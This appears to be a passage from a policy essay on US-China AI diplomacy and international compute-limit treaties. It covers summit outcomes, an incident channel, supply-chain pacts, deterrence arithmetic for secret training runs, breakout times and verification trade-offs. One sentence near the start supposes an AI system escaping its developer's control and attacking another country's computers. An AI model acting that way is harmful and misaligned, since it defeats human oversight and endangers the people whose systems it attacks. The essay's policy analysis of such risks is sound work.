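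The summit still produced the most concrete result of the year. The two governments' statements, quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), describe a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The White House calls the subject "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, while the Chinese text calls it AI. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs but quoted a Beijing analyst who saw an effort to make stability outlast the two leaders' personal relationship.

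A channel for two governments to communicate about incidents could be valuable if, for example, an AI system escaped its developer's control in one country and attacked computers in the other. But it helps only after something has gone wrong, and neither government has to disclose any chips or training runs to use it.

The third meeting took place in Shenzhen on 19 November and lasted an hour. Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026) reports that Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi again asked for human control. Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026) quotes a consultant who thought farm trade would be much easier to advance than AI or chip exports, and that the leaders might prefer to start with it.

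The evidence is weak for reports that Trump and Xi agreed on "minimum guardrails". BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), an aggregator's story, relays an interview in which Trump told NBC that "at least minimum guardrails" would be good, but that he and Xi "didn't get into the definition". The story also quotes Trump saying that he would not allow strong regulation. At most, both leaders supported the idea of guardrails, but neither had turned it into a rule.

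The next day, Bessent gave a more definite account, saying both leaders had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). He also said that the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models was for American developers to keep their lead.

*Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) distinguishes agreements that restrict access to a technology, ban a weapon, limit its numbers or regulate its use in war. A rule about human involvement regulates use. It doesn't require counting chips or limit either country's compute, which helps explain why two rivals could accept it. It would also be very hard to check, because a government could claim that a person had approved a strike when they had only pressed a button. A compute cap limits numbers, so each side would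 have to give something up and let the other verify it.

The leaders plan to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

### The San Francisco Declaration

Four days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States announced an agreement with partners to protect AI supply chains. The State Department listed ten governments: the United States, Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. Deccan Chronicle's *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) also gives ten, but news reports based on the *Financial Times* gave nine. The difference seems to be Singapore, which InternetUA's *9 країн підписали угоду про захист технологій ШІ від Китаю* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of the *Financial Times* story, does not list. Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission planned to sign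 within days.

The partners agreed to treat the security of sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure as a shared responsibility. The definitions are very wide, covering software, materials and know-how as well as ports, transport networks and energy systems. Five working groups will work on areas such as supply chain cooperation and technology security. But as 凤凰网 points out, the partners have no common list of controlled goods and no binding system of joint export restrictions.

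Pax Silica could still become a useful base for a compute register because, with Taiwan taking part, it includes the countries that design and make most leading chips. In *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, Bean notes that critics call it non-binding, unfocused and centred on the United States, but considers it the best-placed group of its kind. Its purpose is an obstacle to an international standard, because the members want to depend less on China, and China would therefore have little reason to trust a register that they ran.

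### When keeping an agreement pays

Suppose that a government has accepted a limit on compute and is deciding whether to break it in secret. If nobody catches it in time, it gains G compared with complying. If the other parties do catch it in time, it loses L, through sanctions, lost access to chips or the collapse of an agreement it valued. With p as the chance of timely detection, the average result of cheating is

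(1 − p) × G − p × L

Compliance pays when this is less than zero, and so when

p > G / (G + L)

If a state's gain from undetected cheating (G) is 3 and its loss from being caught in time (L) is 1, the chance of timely detection must exceed 75 per cent to deter it. If L is 9, the chance need only exceed 25 per cent. A treaty with serious consequences can therefore work even if inspectors miss most violations, while a treaty with mild consequences needs inspectors who catch most of them.

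The gain matters as much as the loss. A government that expected a secret training run to give it lasting dominance might put G at 27. With L still at 9, the required chance returns to 75 per cent. This is one reason beliefs about superintelligence affect the prospects for a treaty so strongly.

Heavier penalties have a cost of their own, because an honest government can face a false accusation. If that happens with probability f and also costs L, the condition becomes

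p > (G + f × L) / (G + L)

If a state gains 3 from undetected cheating (G) and loses 9 when punished (L), a 10 per cent chance of a false accusation raises the chance of detection needed to deter cheating from 25 to about 33 per cent. If an honest government is as likely to be punished as a dishonest one, no penalty can make compliance the better choice.

A less ambitious agreement can work with weaker inspections. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) considers a deal in which the United States and China would declare every training run above a set size in advance but could still carry it out. The only benefit of cheating would be surprise. If that benefit is worth 1 instead of 3, and L is 1, the required chance of detection falls from 75 to 50 per cent. Each side would have some warning of a dangerous model, but the agreement would not stop anyone from building one.

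The numbers in these examples are invented, and no government could measure its own G and L precisely. A leader might also cheat out of fear that the other side was already cheating, even when the calculation favoured compliance.

### Breakout time

Detection is timely only if the other parties can still do something about the violation. Inspectors have to notice it, and governments have to confirm it and respond, before the breakout time ends.

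The table shows the effect for a hidden site with 10,000 H100s running at 40 per cent utilisation, assuming inspectors have a 10 per cent chance of discovering the site in each month it operates.

| Limit on a training run | Breakout time | Chance of discovery before the run ends | Chance if a response takes one month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 3 days | 1% | 0% |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 29 days | 10% | 0% |
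| 10²⁶ FLOP | 9½ months | 63% | 59% |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 8 years | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |

At a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP, a 59 per cent chance of timely detection is enough if G is 3 and L is 9, but not if L is 1. At 10²⁵ FLOP, any response comes too late. Governments could still threaten to punish violators afterwards, which might deter a potential violator unless it expected the new model to protect it from punishment.

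A government could also violate an agreement openly, by expelling the inspectors and starting a forbidden training run on its declared chips. A tenth of the compute in the United States, very roughly 1.2 million H100-equivalents, could reach 10²⁷ FLOP in about 24 days at 40 per cent utilisation. A tenth of China's would need about 170 days. Everyone would notice at once, but that would not stop the run. A smaller total stock of chips, or a cap on how many of them the owner can link together, would help more against this kind of violation than better sensors.

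### Three inspections or seven

The United States and the Soviet Union faced a similar problem when they negotiated a ban on nuclear tests. Instruments could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so on-site inspections mattered. In early 1963 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three a year, while the United States wanted seven. Each number reflected a government's judgement about how much uncertainty it could accept, and its fear of spying. As Daley explains, no technical expert had calculated either figure.

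Seismic measurements could not determine how many inspections were needed. Suppose that a country has 20 unexplained tremors in a year and one of them is a secret test. If inspectors choose tremors at random, three visits have a 15 per cent chance of including the test, and seven have a 35 per cent chance. Seven visits are enough and three are not if deterrence requires a 25 per cent chance, but neither number is close if it requires 75 per cent. The right number therefore depends on how much a country would gain from a secret test and how much it would lose if the other side found out, which seismologists cannot determine.

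The two governments also disagreed about inspection procedures and treaty language, so a compromise of five inspections might not have produced a ban. The treaty they signed later that year did not cover underground tests, the kind that needed inspections.

Negotiators on compute would argue in the same way over whether to monitor clusters of at least 16 H100s or only those of at least 10,000, and whether to allow 20 short-notice inspections a year or five. Better estimates of detection rates would make those arguments clearer, but they would not persuade a government that considers any foreign inspector a spy. The result could be an agreement that, like the 1963 treaty, leaves out what is hardest to check. It would limit large, visible data centres but not small or military sites.

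### Unequal starting positions

An equal limit would require more of the United States, while a freeze would keep China permanently behind. Each government may also expect to be in a better position later, which would give it little reason to sign now. Bessent thinks China is probably many years behind in chips, while InternetUA reports a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that China could lead the world in large language models by 2030.

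Negotiators can partly solve this problem by setting different limits for each country or arranging payments between them. They can also start with an agreement to warn each other, which would neither remove the American lead nor stop China from catching up. Daley thinks such a bargain is most plausible when neither side is certain that a temporary lead will last. A leading country that expected a decisive and permanent advantage would lose by giving warning, and no division of permits would make up for that loss.

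### Military and commercial secrets

Information that shows a country is complying can also help its rival. Daley draws on work by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because the access that assures others of compliance also reveals weaknesses that an enemy could exploit later. A log of a military cluster might prove that no forbidden run took place, but it might also reveal when the cluster is busy, how much of it works and how quickly the armed forces could train a new model.

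Proposals for inspections usually try to protect secrets by limiting what inspectors receive. In Daley's example, a technical office that both countries govern would get only narrowly defined records of chip use. It would ask for supervised access to a site only if the evidence suggested a violation. This could work well for a large civilian data centre but is less convincing for a secret weapons laboratory, because even its existence may be secret.

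Companies' concerns about secrecy are easier to address, because the pass-or-fail checks proposed for declared workloads would protect most of their secrets. Total compute is also less secret than it used to be, since outside analysts already estimate it for the largest developers.

### Distrust of inspectors

Even a well-designed inspection can raise suspicions of spying because it brings someone from a rival country into the facility. Monitoring devices raise the same suspicion, as in the dispute over alleged backdoors in Nvidia's chips.

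Mixed teams and equipment that both sides can examine are the best way to reduce the trust an agreement requires, but they do not help when a government wants a reason to refuse. Daley warns that domestic opponents can point to any remaining uncertainty and demand more inspections than the other side will accept.

### Company lobbying

Chip-makers object to export restrictions, which reduce their sales, and AI developers object to restrictions on training, which delay their work. Industry protests helped to end the AI Diffusion Rule, and the American chip industry has told Congress that compulsory tracking may be infeasible.

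Companies want different things. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the employees' request for an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI. A developer that opposes a national limit might accept an international one, because its foreign competitors would have to slow down too. That argument will not persuade a chip-maker, whose business is to sell more chips. A government that wanted to cap chip production would probably have to overrule the chip industry or compensate it.

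### Disagreement about the risk

A government that considers AI an ordinary technology will see a compute cap as a major burden with no benefit. NIPP goes further, arguing that arms control based on counting and capping does not fit AI because AI is a general-purpose capability and countries compete over its inputs, such as compute, chip plants, talent and energy.

NIPP is right that limiting AI could mean giving up civilian benefits, such as help for hospitals, that limiting missiles would not. But inspectors can count some of the inputs to AI, especially compute. Whether governments fear anything enough to give up part of their own supply is a harder question.

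Governments can cooperate without fearing the same thing. China may worry about losing control of its own systems, while the United States may worry about Chinese models being used in cyberattacks. Both have an interest in learning quickly when an AI system has caused an accident, and the incident channel depends only on that shared interest. Similar interests could lead to secure chips or better reporting rules. A deep limit on compute, however, would require both governments to believe that continuing to compete is dangerous for them even if they win.

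Events could change that belief faster than arguments could. If both governments traced a serious incident to the same cause, each would value an agreement more, which would raise L, the loss from breaking it. The incident could also make each government more determined to control the technology first, which would raise G.

### The speed of change

The warning from Shaw and colleagues about slow rule-making also applies to treaty negotiations. If a treaty takes three years to negotiate and the compute needed for a given capability keeps halving every eight months, a training run at the compute limit will be able to achieve what took about 23 times as much compute when negotiations began.

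A technical body with the power to revise thresholds would help, but it would have to be able to act against the wishes of a great power, and neither the United States nor China is likely to accept that. Governments could avoid much of the problem by starting with rules that do not go out of date so quickly. For example, a serial number for each new chip will still identify it however much algorithms improve.

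### What better verification would change

Better technology would help most with commercial secrets and distrust of inspectors, and least with disagreements over what a treaty is worth.

| Obstacle | What better verification could do | What it would leave |
|---|---|---|
| Unequal starting positions | Measure each side's holdings accurately | The dispute over who gives up what |
| Military secrecy | Reveal less about each site | Sites whose existence is secret |
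| Commercial secrets | Confirm compliance without showing code or weights | Some exposure of a company's plans |
| Distrust of inspectors | Let both sides examine the equipment | Governments that want no foreign checks |
| Company lobbying | Answer the claim that checks are infeasible | Lost sales and delayed models |
| Disagreement about the risk | Make cooperation cheaper to try | The disagreement |
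| Speed of change | Detect violations sooner | Thresholds that go out of date |

Progress on one obstacle can also make another worse. Daley argues that better analysis with AI will find both more violations and more secrets in the same records. Suppose an agreement is worth 4 units to a government, each inspection exposes secrets worth half a unit, and deterrence requires a 75 per cent chance of detection. If each inspection has a 10 per cent chance of finding a violation, the parties need 14 inspections. These would expose secrets worth 7 units, more than the agreement is worth to the government, so it refuses.

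A new method that doubles the chance of detection to 20 per cent cuts the number of inspections needed to seven. If each inspection still does half a unit of harm by exposing secrets, the total is 3.5 units and an agreement becomes possible. But if the new method exposes twice as many secrets per inspection, the total is 7 units again and the government has no more reason to sign than before. Engineers who test a verification method should therefore measure how much a rival could learn from it, as well as how many violations it catches.
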